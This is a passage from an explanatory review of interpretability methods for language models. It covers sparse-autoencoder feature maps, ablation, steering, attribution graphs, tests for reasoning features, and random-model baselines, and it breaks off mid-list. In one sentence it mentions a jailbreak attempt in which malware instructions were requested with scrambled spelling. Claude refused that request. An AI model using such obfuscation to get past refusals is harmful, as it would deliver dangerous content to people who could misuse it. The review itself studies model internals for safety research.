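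Changing the features provides a different kind of evidence. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of features that rise and fall together within a prompt. They gave Gemma 2 2B prompts such as three examples of countries and their capitals followed by "The capital city of China is". At every layer, they kept the five strongest features on each token. They connected two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt correlated above 0.9, and removed any feature that fires on more than 1% of tokens in general. The remaining features formed separate connected groups.

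Two features can easily have a correlation above 0.9. If both fire only on the word "China" in a prompt, their correlation is exactly 1, even if they respond to different things in other prompts. The lines alone would be weak evidence that a group of features represents China. Deng and colleagues tested the groups by switching off the group for the country in the prompt and turning up the group for another country. With the China group off and the Nigeria group turned up, the model answered a question about China's capital with "Abuja". They could also change the relation, so that the model answered a question about China's capital with "Chinese", the answer to a question about its language.

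| Task | Changing the concept | Changing the relation | Changing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The percentages show how often the model gave the answer the researchers were aiming for. For countries, using only the feature with the largest effect succeeded 83% of the time for concepts, 83% for relations and 75% for both. The other features in a group therefore add to the effect, but one feature produces much of it. Most country groups also had specific effects. When the researchers switched off a group for one country or fact, the model still answered nearly all the other country questions correctly, and 93% of the translation questions.

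With verbs, attempts to make the model give a synonym, an antonym or the past tense instead of what the prompt asked for never succeeded. Switching off the verb groups reduced accuracy to between 63% and 73% on all three tasks, so these groups were less specific to individual tasks.

The researchers chose the groups partly by hand, after seeing the effects of switching them off, which probably raised the success rates. But they tested the groups on prompts with different wording, so the results don't depend only on the original sentences. These results are good evidence that some groups of features that fire together share a role, at least for simple facts and translations.

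Labels alone would not have revealed these groups. None of the groups from prompts about Spain had a label that mentioned Spain, and some groups for the word "beautiful" included features labelled as being about Scotland. The density limit also hid frequent features, which can be important even if their lines are uninformative. In early tests, switching them off made the output incoherent.

### Maps that try to distort less

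One way to reduce distortion is to show fewer features. *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents SAE Semantic Explorer, which starts from a list of concepts the user wants to study, such as foods and animals. Each layer of Gemma 2 2B has a dictionary of 65,000 features, and the tool picks those whose labels resemble a concept on the list. It then compares these features by their directions and shows them in two linked views, one of which is an ordinary UMAP map.

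The other view uses ball mapper. The software draws balls of equal radius around some of the features in the full space, until every feature is inside at least one ball. Each ball becomes a node, and a line joins two nodes if their balls share a feature. By default, the software shrinks the radius until no node holds more than five features. A line has an exact meaning that doesn't depend on the flat layout, unlike a gap on a UMAP map.

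In one example, two features for music albums are nearest neighbours in the full space. The UMAP view distorts how close they are, but the ball mapper view puts them in the same node. In another example, a node where food features meet animal features contains features for sugar, honey and bees. The positions of the nodes are still unreliable, because the software either averages the features' UMAP positions or uses a force-directed layout.

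Picking features by label also brings back the problems with labels. A search for "fox" consistently returned features related to Fox News, with "wolf" as the nearest neighbour. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their tool depends heavily on label quality. They show its benefits through selected examples, so it isn't clear how much it reduces mistakes in practice.

*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) describes Concept Explorer, which keeps the whole dictionary but divides the map into levels. The software builds a neighbour graph, as UMAP does, and takes random walks through it. The features these walks visit most become landmarks, which represent the others on a less crowded map. When a user selects a landmark, the software draws a new map of the features around it. The demonstration covers 36,864 features from SmolLM2, a small open model.

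The levels reduce clutter, but the tool arranges features by the meaning of their labels, not by their directions or activations. It also suggests looking for rare concepts among points far from any dense group, but UMAP doesn't reliably preserve those distances.

One cluster on Marcílio-Jr and Eler's map probably contains an artefact of the labelling. GPT-5 mini wrote the labels from passages in which double angle brackets marked the token that activated the feature. Several labels in a cluster about programming and symbols mention these brackets as if they were part of the original text. One describes words for buttons and keyboard keys "highlighted with double-angle-bracket markup". Marcílio-Jr and Eler list such placeholder markers among the concepts their map revealed. GPT-5 mini probably treated the highlighting as part of the pattern, and the map then placed features with this error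 in their labels close together.

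## Does a lit feature show what the model is using to produce its answer?

Suppose a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and a point labelled "Texas" lights up. A reader could draw four different conclusions:

- The feature fires.
- The text contains the concept.
- The model represents the concept.
- The model uses the concept to produce this answer.

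A feature map directly shows only that a feature fires. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature labeled "Texas" fires, and the model answers "Austin." The model may be representing Texas even though the question never mentions it, or the label may be wrong and the feature may fire on any American place name. Even if the model does represent Texas, it may reach "Austin" by another route, such as a direct association between Dallas and Austin. To find out whether the model uses Texas, researchers have to change that part of its internal state and see whether the answer changes.

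The blog post *Watch a Language Model Think* gives a good illustration, though it is one person's example. It uses GPT-2 small with the same layer 8 dictionary as AXON. On the prompt "Water boils at a temperature of", a feature labelled "temperature in degrees F and C" fired, as it should, but the model gave the boiling point as 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. The post includes only the four prompts with the clearest findings, out of 18 tried.

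GPT-2 may have used the feature even though it gave the wrong number. It produced a temperature with a unit, and the feature may have helped to produce "degrees" and "Fahrenheit". A model can represent the topic of temperature without being able to give the boiling point of water. Switching the feature off would show whether the model depended on it for the unit, the number, both or neither.

The post also describes GPT-2 getting stuck on "vida de la vida de la" after the prompt "Do re mi fa sol la". Four features took turns firing as the phrase repeated, and the author concludes that this loop explains the repetition. But the same features would probably take turns if a person had typed the repeated phrase, because they respond to the text, so the pattern doesn't show whether the loop caused the repetition.

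### Ablation, steering and attribution

Ablation is the most direct test of use. The software removes one feature's contribution from the residual stream and runs the remaining layers:

x′ = x − fᵢ dᵢ

One test is to change the feature's contribution to the vector and leave everything else the same, including the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. If the answer changes, the feature's contribution mattered on that prompt.

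Steering increases a feature's contribution, often far beyond its normal range. It shows what the feature can make the model do, which may differ from what the feature does in an ordinary answer. For example, the Llama feature that changed the model's favourite drink to coffee may have little effect on most texts that mention coffee.

Attribution estimates the effect of ablation without carrying it out. For an output score y, such as the logit of "Paris", it is the activation times the gradient:

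attribution = fᵢ × ∂y/∂fᵢ = fᵢ (dᵢ · g)

Here g is the gradient of y with respect to the activation vector, which measures how much y would change if the vector moved slightly in each direction. A single backward pass gives the attribution of every active feature, while ablation needs a separate run for each one.

An invented example shows how much a feature's activation can differ from the model's use of it. A model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", "Rome" or "a". Without any features, these completions score 0, 1 and 2. Three features are active, and each adds its activation times a fixed amount to each score.

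| Feature | Activation | Added to "Paris" per unit | Added to "Rome" per unit | Added to "a" per unit | Probability of "Paris" after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the text | 20 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0 | 87% |
| Capital cities | 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 68% |
| France | 1.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 22% |

With all three features active, the scores are 6.2, 4.4 and 2, and "Paris" has a probability of 85%. The position feature has by far the highest activation, but removing it hardly changes anything. The France feature has the lowest, yet without it the model would answer "Rome" with a probability of 72%. A display that ranked these features by activation would put them in the wrong order of importance to the answer, and one that showed only the top two would leave out the France feature.

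Attribution depends on the choice of y. If y is the score of "Paris" alone, the capital cities and France features both get 3. If y is the gap between the scores of "Paris" and "Rome", the France feature gets 3 but the capital cities feature gets 0, because it raises both scores equally. The capital cities feature helps explain why the model names a capital, but not why it names Paris rather than Rome.

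This may also explain a puzzle in *Watch a Language Model Think*. GPT-2 continued "The big red ball rolled down the" with "hill". The top features had an "attribution coverage" of 545%, meant to measure how much of the output they explain, but the model gave "hill" a probability of only 6.4%. *Watch a Language Model Think* suggests that the model was "deliberating". A simpler explanation is that other contributions were negative, and that the same features raised the scores of alternatives such as "stairs" by similar amounts, which kept the probability of "hill" low.

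In the Paris example, attribution exactly matches the effect of ablation on the scores because every effect is proportional to activation. Real models are more complicated. Suppose a later layer's response equals the sum of two features' activations, up to a maximum of 5. If one feature fires at 8 and the other is off, attribution is zero because a tiny change in activation makes no difference, but ablating the active feature reduces the response from 5 to 0. If both fire at 8, ablating either one alone has no effect, and only ablating both shows that the model depends on them. An ablation that has no effect is therefore weaker evidence than one that does.

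### Features that respond to a concept and features that produce it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give good reasons to expect that steering with the feature that fires most strongly on the word "hair" will fail to make a model write about hair. They examined 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and gave each feature two scores, both based on the 20 tokens that its writing direction promotes most.

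The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the feature most strongly that are also among those 20. It is high if the feature fires on the words it seems to promote. For the output score, the researchers gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and turned the feature up a long way. They then took the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens and calculated:

P = (1 − rank / vocabulary size) × probability

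The output score is the rise in P caused by steering, so it is high if turning up the feature makes the model likely to produce one of those words.

Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third showed the reverse pattern, and those in between tended to score low on both. Only a few features scored high on both.

| Feature in Gemma 2 | Input score | Output score | Effect of turning it up |
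|---|---|---|---|
| "primary", layer 8 | 0.82 | 0.000005 | None at first, then "school school school" |
| "hair", layer 22 | 0 | 0.81 | A sentence about a girl with messy hair |

The "primary" feature made the model continue as if the previous word had been "primary", so it produced "school". The feature's list of promoted tokens contained only forms of "primary", which shows that such lists can mislead for early layers. The "hair" feature had an input score of 0, but it might still fire in texts about hair. For example, it might fire on "her long brown", just before the word "hair", and the input score would miss that.

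The feature that lights up on a word in a map may be different from the one that makes the model produce that word. Some features that scored high for both roles also had unexpected effects. For example, turning up one such feature for "contact" filled the model's text with "lenses".

Choosing features by output score also improved steering on AxBench, though by less than the main reported figure. This benchmark gives steering methods a combined score for whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions.

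| Steering method, Gemma 2 9B | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold gain that Arad and colleagues describe holds only against AxBench's original results. Compared with their own rerun, scores rose by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The filtered results also seem to leave out concepts whose features fail the filter, while the prompting result covers all concepts. Still, features with higher output scores steered better in the researchers' other tests, including when only late layers were compared.

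### Reading a feature's role from its weights

A feature's weights also contain evidence about what it does, which a developer could add to a map without running any text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compare each feature with the parts of the model that it reads from and writes to. They calculate four things:

- which input tokens match the feature's reading direction
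- which output tokens its writing direction promotes
- how it changes its token's query in the next layer, which affects where that token draws information from
- how it changes its token's key, which affects how much later tokens draw on it

A feature can matter a great deal in the attention mechanism's queries and keys without having a recognisable effect on any output word.

Liu and Deng looked for features with a clear token-level meaning by examining the tokens each feature promotes. A feature passed if its top 10 tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and if its effect was concentrated on a few tokens. On average, 24% of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 26% in the 9B model.

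The share of features that pass all three tests, about a quarter, depends partly on the cutoffs, so the other three-quarters aren't necessarily meaningless. The researchers set each cutoff at the median for a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. At that layer, an eighth of the features would pass all three tests if the tests were unrelated, and half would pass if the tests always agreed. A feature for a broad theme or a grammatical pattern could also fail because no small set of words matches the theme or pattern.

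The trends across layers are more informative, because they stayed largely the same when the researchers moved the cutoffs. In Llama 3.1 8B, many features in early layers matched clear groups of input tokens, but almost none promoted clear groups of output tokens. By the last layer, over half promoted clear groups of output tokens. This agrees with what Arad and colleagues found in Gemma using steering.

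Liu and Deng checked their account with ablation. They removed features that promoted a clear group of tokens, each on the text that activated it most. For each one, they also removed a comparison feature that fired at the same position and had a writing direction of the same length, but no clear group of tokens. Removing the feature with a clear group changed the score of its top token more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features.

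Ablation also confirmed the features' roles in attention. Some features focus their token's attention on a few targets. Removing them changed that attention 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a matched feature did. For features that attract attention from later tokens, the ratio was between 9 and 37.

This is strong evidence that the weights reveal real effects, but the test used the most favourable text for each feature. It also measured the score of the feature's own top token, which may not have been a likely answer. If a feature raises the score of "freezer" by 3 when the next word is almost certain to be "the", the feature has an effect but doesn't determine the answer.

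### Graphs that draw influence

Attribution graphs come closer to showing use, because their lines represent estimated influence. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the current version in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Anthropic released tools for making the graphs in May 2025, and Neuronpedia hosts a version that runs in a browser. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) says the graphs only partially reveal a model's steps.

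The graphs use transcoders instead of SAEs. An SAE rebuilds the vector it reads, while a transcoder reads the input to a layer of neurons and predicts that layer's output. Its features therefore stand in for a step of the computation. In Anthropic's transcoders, each feature can help predict the outputs of the neuron layer at its own depth and all later ones. A node in such a graph and a point on an SAE map are different things, even if they have the same label.

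The software replaces the model's neuron layers with these features. For an 18-layer research model, the largest version picked the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To study one prompt exactly, the software adds back whatever the features miss and freezes the attention pattern. The effect of one feature on another is then:

influence of s on t = activation of s × weight from s to t

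These are the lines of the graph, and they end at the possible output tokens, so a user can follow them back from an answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of lines, so the software removes those that matter least. With the default settings, this leaves about a tenth of the nodes and 80% of the explained behaviour.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether a feature's activation or its influence better predicts how much the model uses it. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature and measured how much the model's predictions changed. Influence through all paths in the graph best predicted the change, followed by direct influence on the output, and then activation.

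In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The graph contains separate paths for the approximate size of the total and for its last digit. Reversing the activations of features for the final digit 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. Reversing the features for the final digit 9 gave 91, though by the same logic it should have been 92. These tests confirmed that the paths were separate, but the graph wasn't precise enough to predict every answer.

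#### What the graphs miss

Whatever the transcoder fails to reconstruct appears as an error node. Error nodes influence other nodes, but the graph doesn't show where they come from or what they represent. In one case, a user tried to get malware instructions from Claude by scrambling the spelling of the request, and the model refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what had led to the refusal. This is a serious gap for safety work, where the prompts that matter are often unusual.

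Freezing attention leaves another gap. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku which of three options was the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because of a feature active on option B, but not how it had identified 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention patterns. Lin and colleagues announced circuit tracing with attention on Neuronpedia in April 2026.

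The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although an inactive feature can be part of the explanation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people and facts suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question about a famous athlete, a user would need to see what kept the "can't answer" features inactive.

Even where a graph is complete, the transcoder may reach the same result as the model by a different computation. Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over later layers, so long chains of influence are less reliable than short ones.

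Each graph also covers only one prompt. In a joint review on Neuronpedia, researchers from Anthropic, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and other groups compare the graphs to "execution traces". A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but it doesn't directly show how the model adds numbers in general. The researchers also found that error nodes often prevented them from tracing the important steps.

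Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* shows how a feature's apparent meaning can differ from its effect on the output. The researchers gave GPT-2 small the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which it should complete with a number above 11. One of the most influential features looked like a detector for larger numbers, because in its top activating examples it fired on the later years in lists of dates. But its direct effect was mainly to favour years above 60 whatever the starting year, so it would support 62 even if the war had begun in 1790.

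Another influential feature favoured small numbers, which worked against the right answer. A feature can therefore have high influence without supporting the correct answer. Goodfire notes that the calculation treats each feature in isolation and may not capture how features interact, which could explain some of the mismatch.

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, a newer tool, finds the internal pattern for each word in Claude's vocabulary that makes the model more likely to say that word later. Neuronpedia added a version in July 2026. The lens shows what a model is in a position to talk about, but does not establish what it is using for the current answer.

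### The search for reasoning features

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (January 2026) searched for genuine reasoning features in six open models from the Gemma, Llama and DeepSeek families and found none. Its main results come from Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 4B and a Llama model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers required a genuine reasoning feature to meet three conditions:

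- It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
- It does not fire on other text merely because that text contains phrases such as "therefore".
- It keeps firing when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words.

To find candidate reasoning features, the researchers took 64-token passages from worked solutions to mathematics problems, step-by-step answers to general questions, and ordinary web text, with 1,000 passages from each. They recorded each feature's highest activation in every passage. They then ranked the features by Cohen's d, which is the average of these values on reasoning text minus the average on web text, divided by the standard deviation. The top 100 features for each combination of model, layer and reasoning dataset became the candidates.

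#### Inserting a few tokens

For each candidate feature, the researchers found the tokens and short phrases that activated it most strongly and inserted a few of them into web text. They tried several methods, such as adding three tokens at the beginning, scattering them through the text, or inserting them with the words that usually come before them. They used the method with the largest effect to decide the feature's category.

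| Effect of the inserted tokens | Cohen's d | Share of candidates in the three main models |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.8 or more | 44% |
| Medium | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Small | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Negligible | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

In each combination, between 45% and 90% of the candidates showed at least a small effect. This is good evidence that many respond to particular words, especially the 44% with a large effect. A small effect is weaker evidence, since a feature could track reasoning and also respond slightly to "therefore". Using only the best of several methods also makes the effects look larger.

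#### Searching for counterexamples

The researchers then used Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples to up to 20 of the remaining candidates per combination. Gemini guessed what pattern each feature detected, then wrote two kinds of text to test the guess. The first contained the pattern but no reasoning, and counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature to more than half of its peak on the reasoning samples. The second paraphrased reasoning that had strongly activated the feature, and counted if the activation fell below 5% of that peak. Gemini had up to 10 rounds, and could stop early once it had three of each kind.

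None of the 248 features tested this way qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Gemini classified 236 of them, with high confidence, as responding to something other than reasoning. Many fired on phrases that introduce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or on the formal language of exercises, such as "The problem asks".

The study's simplified model shows how strongly the sparsity penalty can favour such phrases. Suppose that reasoning passages share one cue, such as "wait". The cue always adds the same amount to the activation vector in one direction. The rest of the reasoning adds an equal amount on average, but spreads it over 100 directions that vary from passage to passage. The L1 penalty shrinks each activation by λ/2 and sets any below that size to zero. If both parts have size 1 and λ is 0.5, the cue has an activation of 0.75 after shrinking. The rest has a typical size of 0.1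 in each direction, below the threshold of 0.25, so the SAE keeps about 0.2% of its squared length.

The calculation assumes that the dictionary already has the right directions and leaves out how real SAEs learn. The researchers offer it as motivation for the experiments, not as proof.

#### What would overturn the result

The study doesn't claim that SAEs have no reasoning features. A single feature that passed all three conditions would disprove that claim, and the study's search could have missed one. A feature for one kind of reasoning, such as proof by contradiction, might fire in too few passages to reach the top 100. A feature that depends on a long argument might not fire in a passage of 64 tokens.

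The tests may also be too strict. Many ordinary features fail on some close imitations of their own examples, and an opponent with 10 attempts will find more failures than a random test would. The case against the reasoning features would be much stronger if features with well-established meanings, such as those for Arabic script or errors in code, usually passed the same test. If those features failed just as often, the result would be little evidence about reasoning in particular.

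Inserted tokens raise a similar problem. When "Wait, let me check" appears in the middle of a news article, the model may start to represent the text as the beginning of reasoning. The study counts any resulting activation as evidence against the feature, although the feature could be tracking the model's prediction of what comes next. Testing whether the model then continues with an argument would help distinguish these explanations.

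The researchers acknowledge that reasoning could be spread over many features, with no single feature tracking it. Evidence for this would be a group of features that stays active across rewordings of an argument but is inactive when similar phrases appear without one. Altering the group would also have to change the model's conclusion.

A feature can also fail all three conditions and still affect how a model solves problems. For example, a feature that makes the model write "wait" might cause it to go back and find a mistake. The study tested for such effects with only the top three candidates from one layer of Gemma 3 12B. The researchers added each feature at twice its maximum activation while the model answered AIME mathematics problems and GPQA science questions.

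| Test | No steering | Feature 0 turned up | Feature 578 turned up | Feature 1053 turned up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 10.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 20.2% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

The study's abstract calls these changes minimal, but steering two of the three features cut the GPQA score by about half or more. Such strong steering might damage the model whatever the feature represents, so the drops don't show that the model normally uses these features to reason. A better test would be to ablate each feature at its natural strength and compare the result with removing an unrelated, equally active feature.

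## Would random features or plain neurons give an equally convincing map?

A readable label is weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, because people and labelling models can find a theme in almost any list of examples. In the 2021 BERT study, annotators saw patterns in the top examples for random directions about as often as for neurons. A feature map therefore needs a control, a second map made the same way from something that should contain no learned features. If the two look equally good, the first map's appeal doesn't come from what the model learned.

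### Features of a model that has learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, built controls of this kind from Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of the ordinary models and of three random versions:

- All the weights are random numbers, with the same average and spread as the originals in each weight matrix.
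- The weights are random in the same way, except for the embeddings (the table that gives each token its first vector) and the matching table at the output.
- The weights are the ones Pythia had before its training began.

Llama 3.1 70B labelled 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the labels mainly by fuzzing, which tests whether a scorer can recognise correctly marked tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The SAEs also reconstructed the random models' activation vectors about as well as those of the trained models.

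A further control used the trained model but gave every token a new random vector each time it appeared, so two occurrences of "coffee" had different vectors. Labels for these features scored close to chance. This shows that a label scores well only if the text predicts when the feature fires, but the model need not have learned that relation.

A random network can have such a relation because it still gives each token a vector of its own. Heap and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose the input vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, where D holds the directions and z is a mostly zero list of how much of each is present. A random weight matrix W then turns the input x into:

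Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but the sparse list z stays the same, so an SAE could still recover it. In small tests, random layers also seemed to add sparsity, even when the input was pure noise. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

A point labelled "coffee" could therefore light up on the word "coffee" in a network that can't complete a sentence. The label would be correct, but it would describe the prompt rather than anything the network had learned.

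The features of trained and random models did differ in how many different tokens they fired on. The researchers measured this by entropy:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's total activation, across its top examples, that falls on token t. A feature that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the random models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way. Most of the random models' features therefore probably responded to one or a few particular tokens. Fuzzing suits such features very well, because a scorer can easily check whether the marks are on a particular word, such as "coffee".

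High entropy alone doesn't make a feature abstract. Features from the model that received noise in place of its embeddings also had consistently high entropy, because they fired on unrelated tokens. A feature that has both high entropy and a good label is a better candidate for something the model learned.

Earlier studies found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues' label scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also found a larger gap in their smallest models. Other researchers extracted much more meaningful structure from models trained on chess games than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language may be a special case, because meaningful words are rare and so already form a sparse pattern in the text. They claim only that a high average label score doesn't show that an SAE has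 learned something from a trained model, not that SAEs learn nothing from such models.

### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the language model alone and restricted the SAE. They compared fully trained SAEs with three baselines:

- **Frozen decoder:** the features' writing directions stay at random values, while the encoder trains as usual.
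- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the writing directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- **Frozen encoder:** the reading directions stay random, while training sets the thresholds and the writing directions.

The main results come from SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and an average of 160 active per token. Label scores were 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.87 for the one with a soft-frozen decoder. Chance was 0.5, because half of the test passages activated the feature and half were random passages that didn't.

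Two other tests measured how useful the features are. In probing, a simple classifier tries to detect a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, using only the feature that best separates texts with the concept from texts without it. In causal editing, the researchers replace some of the feature activations on "Paris" with those from "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French.

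| SAE (BatchTopK) | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing | Variance accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 85.2% |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 78.5% |
| Frozen decoder | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 57.0% |
| Frozen encoder | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 47.5% |

The paper's summary compares the best baseline score on each test with the trained SAE's score, 0.69 with 0.72 on probing and 0.73 with 0.72 on editing. The two baseline scores come from different baselines, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on everything. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better than the baselines in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing, 20 of 30 on editing, and all 30 on reconstruction.

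The editing score averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. At layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs scored only 0.53. A frozen dictionary that explained none of the variance and performed exactly at chance in probing still scored 0.485, so the test can hardly distinguish a good dictionary from a broken one at that layer. Layer 12 of Gemma leaves more room to tell dictionaries apart, but the frozen decoder's 0.55 is only a little better than no edit.

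#### How random are the baselines?

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests, because training can move each direction until its cosine with its starting point falls to 0.8. At that limit, a direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its starting point that training favours, whereas two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. But this freedom can't explain all of the decoder's performance. When Korznikov and colleagues raised the limit to 0.95, which reduces that 0.6 to 0.31, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

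In both decoder baselines, the encoder can also learn when each feature should fire. Labels describe when features fire, so features can get good label scores even if their decoder directions are random. The frozen encoder is the most relevant control for a map, because a map shows when features fire and in this control random directions determine what each feature responds to. Only about 30% of its features had label scores above 0.7, which is much less alarming than the comparison of 0.87 with 0.90.

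But 30% of 73,728 is about 22,000 features. Someone who displayed only the features with good labels could fill a large map with random reading directions, and a visitor would see nothing wrong with it. Many maps and most published examples involve some selection like this.

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary SAEs also stay close to their random starting points. In one training run, the SAE accounted for 80% of the variance after 5% of the steps, when most of its writing directions had barely moved. By the end, it accounted for 86%. They measured the directions only during the first 10% of training, so the measurements don't show where the features ended up.

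Comparisons between training runs suggest that many features move much further. If two SAEs start from unrelated directions and both stay within the 0.8 limit, two features moving toward the same target would reach a cosine of only about 0.36 (0.6 × 0.6). Paulo and Belrose found that 30% of the features in their Llama dictionaries matched across seeds at 0.7 or higher, so those features can't all have stayed near their starting points. A match in another run is therefore better evidence that a feature reflects the model than a good label is.

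#### Known features that the SAE misses

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activation vectors with 100 entries, each made by combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions. Each SAE had 3,200 features, with the number active at a time set to match the data. A direction counted as recovered if at least one feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

When all 3,200 directions were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK recovered only three, although it accounted for about 67% of the variance, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka did about as badly. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs accounted for 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%.

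This problem is harder than the one in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial test, where an SAE recovered all 50 directions. The SAEs here recovered almost exclusively the most common directions, which makes the result less bad for map readers than it sounds. If the recovered 7% to 9% were exactly the most common ones, they would account for 50% to 59% of all the times a direction was present. A lit point for a common concept would then deserve more trust than one for a rare concept.

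The artificial directions occur independently of one another, unlike concepts in language. TopK's advantage also didn't carry over to Gemma, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. They recommend training the three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each test. Each of their SAEs took about 12 hours on one GPU, so the makers of a public map could probably do the same.

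### The return to neurons

A map could also skip the SAE and show the model's own neurons. Researchers turned to SAEs largely because neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated patterns, and many still take that view. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a method for explaining such neurons, for which a single description tends to be vague. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used them to trace how a model reaches an output.

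In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence against neurons. Cammarata works at Goodfire and started the 2023 OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to label neurons. The essay treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls them its two poles. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, it estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

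Figures from 2023 were much lower. The OpenAI project found about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure, and the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14. Cammarata credits the change to better tools and newer models, but the result also depends on what counts as a single job. The essay describes a neuron that at first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and counts such offshoots as related.

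A determined reader could invent a similar chain between almost any two phrases. One control would be to mix the offshoots of different neurons and ask raters which sets belong together. Cammarata's observations of neurons growing during training are better evidence than a story made up afterwards, because they show the order in which the meanings appeared. The essay warns that the 90% figure depends on how far down the activation range one looks and on what counts as one thing.

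#### Goodfire's measurements

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), appeared on November 10 and studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small groups of neurons called experts. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on every token, the model's prediction loss rose by 2.9%. The strongest 7.8% therefore account for most of the expert neurons' contribution to the model's predictions.

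They then grouped each neuron's strong firings by which neurons caused them and which neurons used them. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. This part of the paper also includes random-direction baselines, the kind of control needed in light of the BERT result.

AI agents wrote a description of each neuron by running experiments on it, and the researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

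- **Detection:** a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time against random text.
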